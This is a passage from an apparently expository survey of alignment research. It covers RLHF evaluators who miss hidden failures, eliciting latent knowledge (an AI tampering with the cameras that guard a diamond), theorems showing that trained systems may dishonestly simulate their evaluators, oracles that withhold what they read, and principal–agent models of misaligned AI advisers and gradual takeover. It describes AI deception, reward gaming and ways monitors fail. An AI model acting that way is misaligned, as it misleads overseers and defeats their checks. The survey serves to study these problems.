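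Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long sources. That reasonably describes some real feedback, though the original paper doesn't mention it. Withholding the passage also makes the reading experiment closely match Lang's model, since the reward depends on the argument and not on the passage that would show whether the argument is true. The corrected run suggests that a reward model given the passage mostly rewards right answers. However, Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model with the passages cut as before. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so a partial view doesn't always make a model worse. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than its many citations imply, and its programming result is sounder than its reading result.

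### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies find the same pattern in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about advising shoppers, the model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and true statements chosen to mislead.

*RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to when people give feedback. A shopper who rates an assistant before the product arrives is rating her own prediction of how it will turn out, so the assistant can get a higher rating by making her too optimistic. The paper proposes simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards. In the installation example, an evaluator who tried to use CUDA first would discover the failure and give a rating of −5, whatever the log showed. This works only if the consequences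 appear soon enough or the simulation gets them right.

Li and colleagues add a monitor without changing what the evaluator sees. The monitor is a second model that reads the AI's whole history and looks for deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and the AI loses reward if the verifier confirms it. They prove that the AI will stop deceiving if the expected penalty is larger than how much more the evaluation overrates the deceptive policy than the honest optimum. The verifier can make mistakes, as long as its scores are off by less than half the smallest gap between a correct report and an incorrect one. In tests on agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the best alternative by 26% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It still worked when the monitor was much weaker than the agent.

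A penalty for deception doesn't remove overjustification. If the AI in the installation example lost more than 4 for each hidden failure, hiding would score worse than installing openly. But the evaluator would still rate an open installation at −1/2 and doing nothing at −1, so training would produce an AI that openly makes pointless installation attempts.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a visible failure, and sometimes code with a silent defect that still passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. The study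 shows that real evaluators can supply the kind of feedback that Lang's model requires, in which visible failures are rated low and hidden ones high. It doesn't show that training on this feedback would produce more silent defects, because nobody trained a model on these judgments.

### Seeing less and understanding less

The participants in that study could have read every line of the code. Like them, many real evaluators can see the whole output but lack the time or expertise to judge it. Lang and colleagues distinguish this from strict partial observation, where the record lacks necessary facts and even unlimited time wouldn't help. They chose to study the strict case partly because it is easy to model.

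The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification assumes a true return, a perceived return that depends only on the history, and a policy that is optimal for the perceived return. It holds regardless of why the two returns differ. An evaluator who reads a complete proof but can't tell whether it is valid will therefore mislead training in the same way as one who never sees the proof. So will an evaluator with a stable prejudice in favour of long answers. But because the theorem covers any stable error, developers can't use it to work out how large the error will be or what causes it.

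The correction for partial views is harder to apply when an evaluator sees everything but misjudges its features, such as whether a proof is correct. Lang and Forré extend the correction to this case, but someone then has to specify what the evaluator will believe about every proof she might see. When a log is hidden, a developer can work out which histories look identical by reading the logging code. No comparable code exists for a tired reviewer, whose mistakes depend on the time of day, the page layout and what she was taught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes some shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code which passes its unit tests is correct. These shortcuts are regular enough to model roughly, but they could change as soon as a reviewer notices that one has misled her.

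The AI also has more influence over what the evaluator understands than over what she observes. In Lang's model, a fixed function determines what the evaluator sees of each state, so the AI can change what she sees only by changing which states occur. But an AI that writes for a reader can make a fault harder to find in many small ways, as Wen's trained model did by writing tangled programs. Training also affects which faults remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that optimising AI-written research to look right to human judges leaves errors like the ones people miss, so a later human review will tend to miss them too.

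If the evaluator lacks facts, the developers can log more, show her the outcome or pay for a few complete inspections. If she lacks understanding, she needs help interpreting what she already has, and a longer log may make her judgment worse. Lang and colleagues suggest letting her question the AI about whatever she can't see. But the AI also learned to answer questions through feedback, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when the mistakes in such feedback are learnable, training favours a system that gives the answers its evaluator would expect.

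## Asking a system about facts its trainers cannot check

Asking an AI about things its evaluator can't see helps only if the AI answers honestly, and it is unclear how developers could train it to be honest about things they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and introduced its best-known example.

### The vault and the reporter

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and its video would look just as good.

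Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. Installing more cameras would also help, but the AI would then search for plans that look good on those cameras too.

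Developers can train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened. A reporter that does well on them may be a direct translator, which works out what is going on from the predictor's computations and describes it in human terms. Or it may be a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes. Otherwise, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training and differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

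Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any proposal if they can describe a coherent situation in which it fails. Several attempts to fix the problem with better data fail this test. For example, a human operator could plan some tampering herself and label the result, which would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human might think of, and it would miss any trick that no human could think of. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor may learn things in training that people couldn't learn with the same amount of computation. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may not contain human concepts such as "diamond".

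### Writing the problem down

Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the problem formally in June 2026, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, a system reads a program and reports whether it is correct. An engineer labels the programs used in training, but some contain faults too subtle for her to find.

They represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables. An arrow into a chance node means that its probabilities depend on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. The diagram supplies all the probabilities except those of the decision, which come from the decision-maker's policy. A simple diagram for the code example has five nodes:

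| Node | Kind | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| X: the program | Chance | None |
| Y: whether it is correct | Chance | X |
| E: the engineer's verdict | Chance | X |
| D: the system's answer | Decision | X |
| U: the reward, 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise | Utility | D, E |

A variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. When a fault is subtle, Y is latent for the engineer because she can read the program but has to infer whether it is correct. Developers can therefore base the reward on E but not on Y.

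In this case, the system and the engineer read the same text and differ only in what they infer from it. The standard Bayesian model can't represent that difference, but the diagram can, because it includes the engineer's errors in how her verdict depends on the program.

The objective model describes how the world works, and a separate diagram, the subjective model, describes how the system believes it works. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system is never wrong about what it observes and that both models contain the same variables, which sets aside any mismatch between human and machine concepts.

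An answer is truthful if D = Y, and honest if it is the value of Y that the system considers most probable given what it observes. Suppose the system thinks a program is 60% likely to be correct, but the program has a fault. The honest answer is "correct", and answering "incorrect" would be truthful but dishonest. An honest system can be wrong because it lacks information, for instance if the program calls a library the system can't see. It can also be wrong because its subjective model is poor, for instance if it believes a safe function is unsafe.

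This standard of honesty is coarse, since a system that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure should both say "correct". Friedl and colleagues chose it because language models mostly make assertions and don't state probabilities.

A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns the data into a trained system. A strategy solves the problem if it produces a capable system that answers honestly, including about variables the developers cannot observe.

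Economists have ways to make honesty the best strategy. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest average reward for reporting her real probabilities. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to her. These methods take a person's aims as given and need a real payment each time, but developers want training to shape the system's aims so that it later answers honestly even when no reward follows.

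### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues first prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system is honest exactly when it is truthful. The main condition is that the system's observations determine the answer, meaning that for every program it might see, one answer has probability 1 in the objective model.

Capability here means low regret, where regret is the expected reward that the system gives up compared with the best possible policy. The regret has to stay low across many changes to the environment, such as a different mix of programs or a stricter engineer. Richens and Everitt had already proved that a system with this property must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. The rest of the argument takes a few steps:

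1. If the regret is at most δ, each probability in the system's model differs from the objective one by at most C × δ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment.
2. The true answer has probability 1 in the objective model, so the system gives it at least 1 − Cδ.
3. Once Cδ is below 1/2, the system considers the true answer more probable than any other. Its honest answer is then the true one.

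If C were 10, for example, a regret below 0.05 would be enough.

This suggests that developers could get a system to answer honestly by rewarding true answers. If the checker never made mistakes, the system would maximize its expected reward by reporting its best guess, even if its guesses were sometimes wrong.

The theorem also requires that the system's answer affect only the system's reward, so the engineer's verdict can't depend on what the system tells her. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that argues for its answers and persuades the person judging them, as some models trained on human feedback have learned to do.

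### When the engineer makes mistakes

Some of an engineer's mistakes don't give the system a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose the engineer always judges programs correctly but randomly clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The true answer still matches her recorded verdict 90% of the time, so it remains the best answer to give.

Predictable mistakes are worse. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. Suppose the engineer misses the fault in 80% of the programs that have it. A system that recognises the fault then earns 0.8 on average by calling such a program correct and 0.2 by calling it incorrect. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the system sees, the verdict it should expect differs from the most probable truth.

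They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. Such a system is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give. This generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be an automated test. In the proof, the reward is highest when the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so an optimal system says that the program with the race condition is correct. By the previous theorem, a capable enough system believes that the program is faulty, so its answer contradicts its belief.

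The guarantee covers only "robustly capable" systems, which here means systems that are optimal on every training distribution. Suppose race conditions occur in 2% of the training programs, and the engineer is right about all the others. The simulator earns 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.996 on average, while an honest system earns 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984. A real training run could easily stop at the honest system, and most developers would call it capable, but the theorem does not cover it, because its score is not optimal. Further training on the same labels would still push that system away from honesty.

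### When the engineer makes no mistakes

The developers might respond by removing every program that the engineer could misjudge. She is then right about everything in training, but the system may meet race conditions once it is in use:

| Program | Used in training | Engineer's likely verdict | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
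| Obvious bug | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Race condition | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The impossibility theorem covers this case. It assumes that the reward reflects the evaluator's best guess, that she makes no mistakes in training, and that she would make some on another distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof runs as follows:

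1. Define two goals. "Truth" pays 1 for the answer most likely to be true given the program. "Agreement" pays 1 for the answer that matches the engineer's verdict.
2. In training, her verdict is always the true answer. The two goals therefore pay the same for every answer, and the same policies are optimal for both.
3. Consider a system that has an accurate model of the world and is optimal for Agreement everywhere, including on programs with race conditions.
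4. By step 2, this system is also optimal for Truth throughout training, so it counts as robustly capable there.
5. The strategy could produce any robustly capable system, so it could produce this one.
6. When this system later meets a race condition, it says "correct", because it expects the engineer to say so. Its own model shows that the program is faulty, so the answer is dishonest.

Steps 1 to 5 apply beyond honesty, because Friedl and colleagues first prove them as a general lemma about any two goals that training can't tell apart but that call for very different behaviour elsewhere. The developers here know exactly what they are rewarding but not what the system has learned to aim for, whereas the ambiguity Lang and colleagues found in human feedback is about what the evaluator values.

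Hiring a better engineer lets the developers include race conditions in the training set, but the theorem still applies as long as there is some other fault that she would miss. To avoid it this way, the developers would need an evaluator who is right about every program the system could be given, and with such an evaluator they wouldn't need to ask the system.

### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's abstract states the result for any training strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour, but the proof also assumes that the strategy doesn't favour one capable system over another. It isn't obvious that real training meets this condition. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, finds some solutions much more readily than others. Honesty may be easier to learn because an honest system only has to judge the program, while a simulator also has to model the engineer.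 But a language model already has a good model of what people say, and predicting that an engineer will miss a fault may take less work than finding the fault. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of making training favour the direct translator and concluded that none was sufficient in the worst case.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to favour honesty. The method separates facts from claims before training begins. The engineer's label would enter the data as "an engineer wrote that this program is correct", while "this program is correct" would be a separate statement whose truth the system has to infer. The system learns to approximate the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign given all the data, so it should treat the label as something to explain, perhaps by the engineer's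 habit of missing race conditions, rather than as an answer to copy.

Bengio and colleagues give guarantees that depend on their assumptions, and they describe what the labelling step must achieve but provide no algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that wording alone doesn't determine what a statement means to the system, so the wider pattern of evidence must determine it. The original difficulty could return if all the evidence fits both "this program is correct" and "a very careful engineer would find no fault in this program", because the system could then learn to treat the first statement as if it meant the second.

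Developers can also look inside the system. The theorem is about training that depends on behaviour, and an honest system and a simulator can behave identically in training while computing their answers differently. If a tool could read the system's belief about a program, developers would not need the system's answer. But researchers have to develop and test such a tool on cases where they know the answer, and it may fail on cases where they don't.

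Finally, the theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, and the risk may be small in practice. Finite data never logically rule out strange behaviour outside the training data. For example, correct sums of small numbers can't rule out a system that adds large numbers wrongly. Yet people often trust trained systems beyond their training data, often with good reason. A simulator is more worrying than an arbitrary failure because it reproduces the process that generated the labels. How often training produces a simulator is an empirical question.

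### Experiments on hidden knowledge

When nobody knows the answer to a question, nobody can mark the system's answer right or wrong. Researchers therefore test a method on questions whose answers they know, without giving the method those answers.

One approach reads the answer from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples of tasks such as predicting nearby words or judging whether a statement was true. They then applied the oracles to models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a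 hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

The oracles often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty. This matters little when the researchers planted the secret word themselves, but an auditor who didn't know the word couldn't tell which answers were right.

An oracle can also learn not to report what it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations might make it a specialist in that model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still detectable in the last oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information and failed to report it. The 94% isn't comparable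 with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues found, because the models differed and those in the newer test were trained only on the word game. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to get around the impossibility theorem, because an oracle is itself a reporter whose training can go wrong.

Natural language autoencoders are trained without human labels, so they have no human verdicts to imitate. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. But a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while simple classifiers were still better at sorting the same activations. It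 also reports a finding that tools of this general kind often output their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's, and that existing tests can be solved from the conversation transcript alone. Newer tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) use facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. To check that this knowledge is latent, the researchers also ask the model for it in 32 different phrasings. The dataset records the writers' languages, so here too the researchers know the answers.

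In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) in effect accept that a system will simulate its evaluator, and try to make it simulate a better one. Each training prompt describes the evaluator. After training, the prompt describes a more reliable evaluator than any the system has encountered. In the code example, the training labels might come from engineers who had ten minutes or an hour to review the code, and the developers would then ask for the verdict of an engineer who never makes mistakes.

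In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems. The more suggestible the evaluator, the more reward the model received for agreeing with a wrong answer, and with the most suggestible evaluators it received more for this than for correctly disagreeing. When told after training that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator, although three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. In another experiment, with politically slanted articles as training data, the method raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

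These tests are far from the hard case, because a language model can already do one-digit sums and recognize unbiased writing fairly well. For a fault that no engineer has found, "an engineer who never errs" could again mean either someone who knows the truth or someone only as careful as people can be.

The experiments closest to the hard case use no labels for the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and then train the model on them. They tested this on pairs of blog posts, where the task was to say which one a man had written. The model was right 80% of the time, as often as when trained on true labels, while people managed about 60%. So the method drew out an ability that human supervisors lacked. However, it finds whichever concept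 is most salient to the model, which may not be truth. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how serious this problem is by comparing label-free methods with methods that train a system on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer harder ones correctly, the first strategy Christiano and colleagues considered. None was reliable. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods gave answers that tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.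 A system that follows such remarks is already partly reporting what someone believes instead of what is true.

One of Canavan and colleagues' tests, which resembles the code example, was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training in which at least 99% of the examples were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector trained only on labelled statements that one number is larger than another scored 0.87 with a large model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The same detector scored only 0.67 with a smaller model. Canavan and colleagues could make these comparisons because they had kept the correct labels for the test. They warn that without such labels, people may not discover that a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

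## An AI adviser whose goals differ from the overseer's

Most of the models so far give the AI and its overseer the same or nearly the same payoff. If training leaves a system with goals that differ from its overseer's, it may have reasons to mislead her. Economists have used principal–agent models to study this situation among people since the 1970s.

### What the principal pays for not knowing

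*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether her miner works hard. A good result is worth 2,000 to her and a bad one 500. The probability of a good result is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if he idles. He has no other job to go to, so she can set a fixed wage of zero, but then he idles and her expected profit is 1,000. If she instead pays him a bonus of 100 for a good result, he works hard and her expected profit rises to about 1,433.

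A bonus of 100 is just enough if hard work costs the miner 33. An owner who could see him work would pay him 33 and keep 1,467. Because she has to pay for results, she pays 67 on average, and the miner keeps 33 after the cost of his work. Economists call this an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the cost of the work because the principal can't see everything.

The rent exists because his wage can't fall below zero. If he had the money, she could sell him the mine for up to 1,467. He would then work hard because he owned the gold, and she would lose nothing by not seeing him work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this solution, which requires an agent who can pay and doesn't mind risk.

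Hidden information also leaves the principal worse off. Suppose a job is worth 100 to her and costs a contractor either 20 or 50, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. If she knew his cost, she would pay exactly that and keep 65 on average. Since she doesn't, her best offer is 50, which leaves her with 50 and gives a low-cost contractor a rent of 30 above his cost. If the higher cost were 80 instead, her best offer would be 20. A high-cost contractor would refuse it, so half the time the job would not get done, even though it is worth more than it costs.

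### Whether asymmetry is enough to cause failure

LaCroix argues that conflicting interests are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal–agent problem. The mine example supports the claim that they are not sufficient. The owner and the miner want different things, but if she can see his effort and enforce a contract, she gets the work at cost.

The second half amounts to the claim that information asymmetry alone can cause failure. Rauba and colleagues disagree. They think agents with fully aligned incentives would report truthfully, so the asymmetry would do no harm.

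The File Deletion Game is a counterexample to Rauba and colleagues' view that information asymmetry is harmless between parties with the same aims. The human and the AI share a payoff, yet they earn 7/4 when the AI can't say which code it has and 2 when it can. Asymmetry between such parties is harmless only if reports are free, detailed enough and understood. Rauba and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. They say supervisors know less than their agents because checking takes time and models can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

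When the adviser and overseer share the same goals, fuller reports or easier ways to ask questions can remove the loss caused by information asymmetry. An adviser with different goals may still have reasons not to report honestly, even if it can communicate everything it knows.

### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of such an adviser. A sender learns the state and sends a message, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, and the receiver can't check it.

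Suppose an AI adviser knows what share t of a testing budget a project needs, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overseer chooses a share a and loses (a − t)². The adviser loses (a − t − 0.1)², so its loss is smallest when she chooses a share 0.1 above what the project needs. Perhaps its training rewarded finding faults without penalizing spending on tests.

Exact figures can't be trusted here. If the overseer believed them, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer report can be credible. Let the adviser say "low" if t is below some cut x and "high" otherwise:

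1. She responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high".
2. When t is exactly x, the adviser has to be indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal share, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses.
3. Halfway between them is x/2 + 1/4, so x = 0.3. She spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

If the project needs 0.25, the adviser would like 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

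Three messages are impossible here. With a bias of b, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 in this case. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the three would need a total length of 1.2, more than the 1 available. With two messages, the cut between the ranges is at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, so the adviser can convey nothing at that bias or above.

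| Adviser's bias | Most messages possible | Overseer's average loss if she listens and decides | Her average loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

The last column shows that, at every bias in the table, the overseer would do better to let the adviser set the budget, so keeping the final decision does not necessarily keep her safe. The adviser's decision would be off by exactly the bias, but it would use everything the adviser knows. With a bias of 0.1, she could lower her loss slightly further, to 0.0087, by letting the adviser choose any share up to 0.9.

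This holds only for small biases. If the bias is above about 0.29, she does better to ignore the adviser and always spend half the budget, so she has to know how large the bias is. Losses in this model are also never catastrophic, but an overseer who suspects that the adviser might do something terrible with the budget has good reason to keep the decision, even if she gets worse advice.

Two messages are the most that the parties can achieve, and they may communicate nothing. If the overseer ignores the adviser, the adviser has no reason to say anything informative, and she then has no reason to listen. This "babbling" outcome is an equilibrium at any bias. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof that informative equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

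The adviser in this model gets its knowledge without using any resources. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies a sender that must spend resources to acquire information, and finds that in every equilibrium it passes on everything it has learned, because it has no reason to acquire details it won't use. The receiver may still end up poorly informed, because the sender investigates less. An AI that has to run resource-intensive tests may therefore have little to hide, but this doesn't apply to what it learned in training without using its own resources.

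Cheap talk models also assume that the adviser can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models in which the adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Those models may fit an AI that has to attach its test logs.

### Committing to a way of reporting

The adviser is worse off because of its own bias. Its average loss is 0.041 with two messages, but would be 0.01 if it always told the truth and the overseer believed it. It would therefore prefer to commit to honesty before learning t. Once it knows t, however, it would rather exaggerate, and the overseer knows this.

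*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, models a sender that can commit in advance to a rule for what it reveals. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case, facing a judge who wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who could only assert guilt would never get a conviction, while a prosecutor who ran a perfect investigation would get a conviction in 30% of cases.

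The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation and committing to report what it finds. Suppose the investigation produces incriminating evidence against every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The evidence then appears in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows how the investigation works and that only 30% are guilty. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

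Commitment leads to honesty in the budget example and to slanted evidence in the courtroom. The receiver does at least as well in both cases as with no advice, because someone who knows how a signal works can always ignore it.

Fixing a trained system's parameters before it sees a case does not by itself commit the system in the way the prosecutor is committed. The parameters may implement a policy of working out, case by case, which message best serves the system's goals, and the prosecutor gives up that freedom. Commitment would also require the overseer to know the policy. A developer who chooses safety tests in advance and promises to publish the results is closer to the prosecutor. Even if every published result is accurate, the developer may have chosen tests that a dangerous system would often pass.

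### Advice that other people can hear

An adviser that shares its user's goals may still do harm if someone with different goals receives its advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked how a coworker might try to make the user unhappy. The answer would help a target prepare or a bully plan, and the chatbot can't tell which of them is asking.

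In one model, a defender and an attacker play a game whose state only the AI knows. The AI wants to help the defender, but both players see and trust any advice it gives. Suppose a treasure is in one of two places, and the players split it if they both look in the right one. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI could tell only the defender where to look, she would expect 3/4. If it tells both, they go to the same place and each gets half, so the AI's knowledge doesn't help her.

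Sometimes the AI can help by revealing only some facts. In another game, there are four equally likely states. If the players know the state, the defender is sure to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Both average 1/2 whether the AI always announces the state or never does. If it announces the state only when this helps the defender, her average rises to 3/4. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, even for a restricted class of security games.

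In both of these games, the defender's gain is the attacker's loss. Without that restriction, an informed and well-meaning AI can leave the defender worse off than having no AI at all. Suppose she is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which, and can prove it publicly. The attacker then chooses what to do, with these payoffs:

| What he does | Her payoff if she is strong | His payoff if she is strong | Her payoff if she is weak | His payoff if she is weak |
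|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves her alone | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker's expected payoff is 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor one and 1 from no attack. He therefore chooses the minor attack, and she gets 2.

With the AI, a strong defender gets 3, because the AI proves that she is strong and the attacker leaves her alone. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak, so he launches a major attack and a weak defender gets −10. Her average is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. The AI would serve her better by always staying silent, but it can't commit to this, because speaking up helps her whenever she is strong.

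Private advice can have the same effect. In another of the paper's games, the AI tells only the defender the state, so she can make a correct guess that she would otherwise be too cautious to attempt. The attacker expects this and changes his move, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 2.

These results depend on the attacker knowing that the AI is present and what information it has. They also depend on the AI deciding what to say case by case, so a developer might avoid the loss by training a system never to answer a certain type of question. Refusing only when an answer would do harm wouldn't work, because the refusals themselves would reveal information.

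Mattsson and colleagues also prove a result about players who lack computing power rather than information. In almost every zero-sum game, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can compute the attacker's best strategy relatively easily. Public advice that gives the defender her best strategy in every such game therefore also lets a capable attacker work out his own.

### Whether agency theory says anything about AI

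Paul Christiano has described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and some come to seek influence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson interprets this as a prediction of enormous agency rents and losses, and objects that nothing in the economics of agency supports it. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and therefore as smart as an agent can be, yet these models predict only modest rents. Hanson asks whether a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with abler ministers, and thinks anyone who says AI is different needs to argue why.

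The point about rationality is weaker than it looks. The miner is perfectly rational, but he can only work or idle, so extra intelligence would give him nothing new to do. The mine's owner is just as rational, and she knows both of his options. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, asked several contract theorists, and found two papers. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Hanson is therefore right that economists haven't found smarter agents to be more dangerous, but they have hardly studied the question.

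Hanson also lists conditions that do make agency problems harder, such as agents who hide more from the principal and from each other, or who coordinate easily. Copies of one AI system might coordinate very easily, but copying also makes it easier for AI systems to compete for the same work, and Carlier and Davidson note that competition reduces rents.

Edward V of England was a young monarch of twelve in 1483, when the uncle appointed to protect him took his throne. An agent whom nobody can punish may take everything. The case shows how much the modest rents depend on enforcement, though it doesn't show that abler regents are worse than dull ones, which was Hanson's question. Stuart Armstrong raised the enforcement objection to Hanson, and Carlier and Davidson reply that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That reply seems too quick, because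 people can't respond to a breach they haven't noticed, and they don't notice one when the AI's actions are hidden.

Christiano replies, in a passage Carlier and Davidson quote, that the scenario doesn't require unusual rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer and more influential over time. People might become richer too, but their share of influence over the future would shrink, and a conflict could leave them worse off in absolute terms. On this account, the main loss comes after the delegated work is done, when principal–agent models no longer apply. Carlier and Davidson conclude that existing models provide little evidence either way, though new ones could help estimate the rents.

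### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economics of contracts to explain why reward functions go wrong. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify every fact. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so developers should expect gaps and design for them.

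Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution will require AI that can consult such outside norms. Language models have since learned a great deal about these norms from text, so the harder question now is whether a system will follow them when its reward doesn't require it to.

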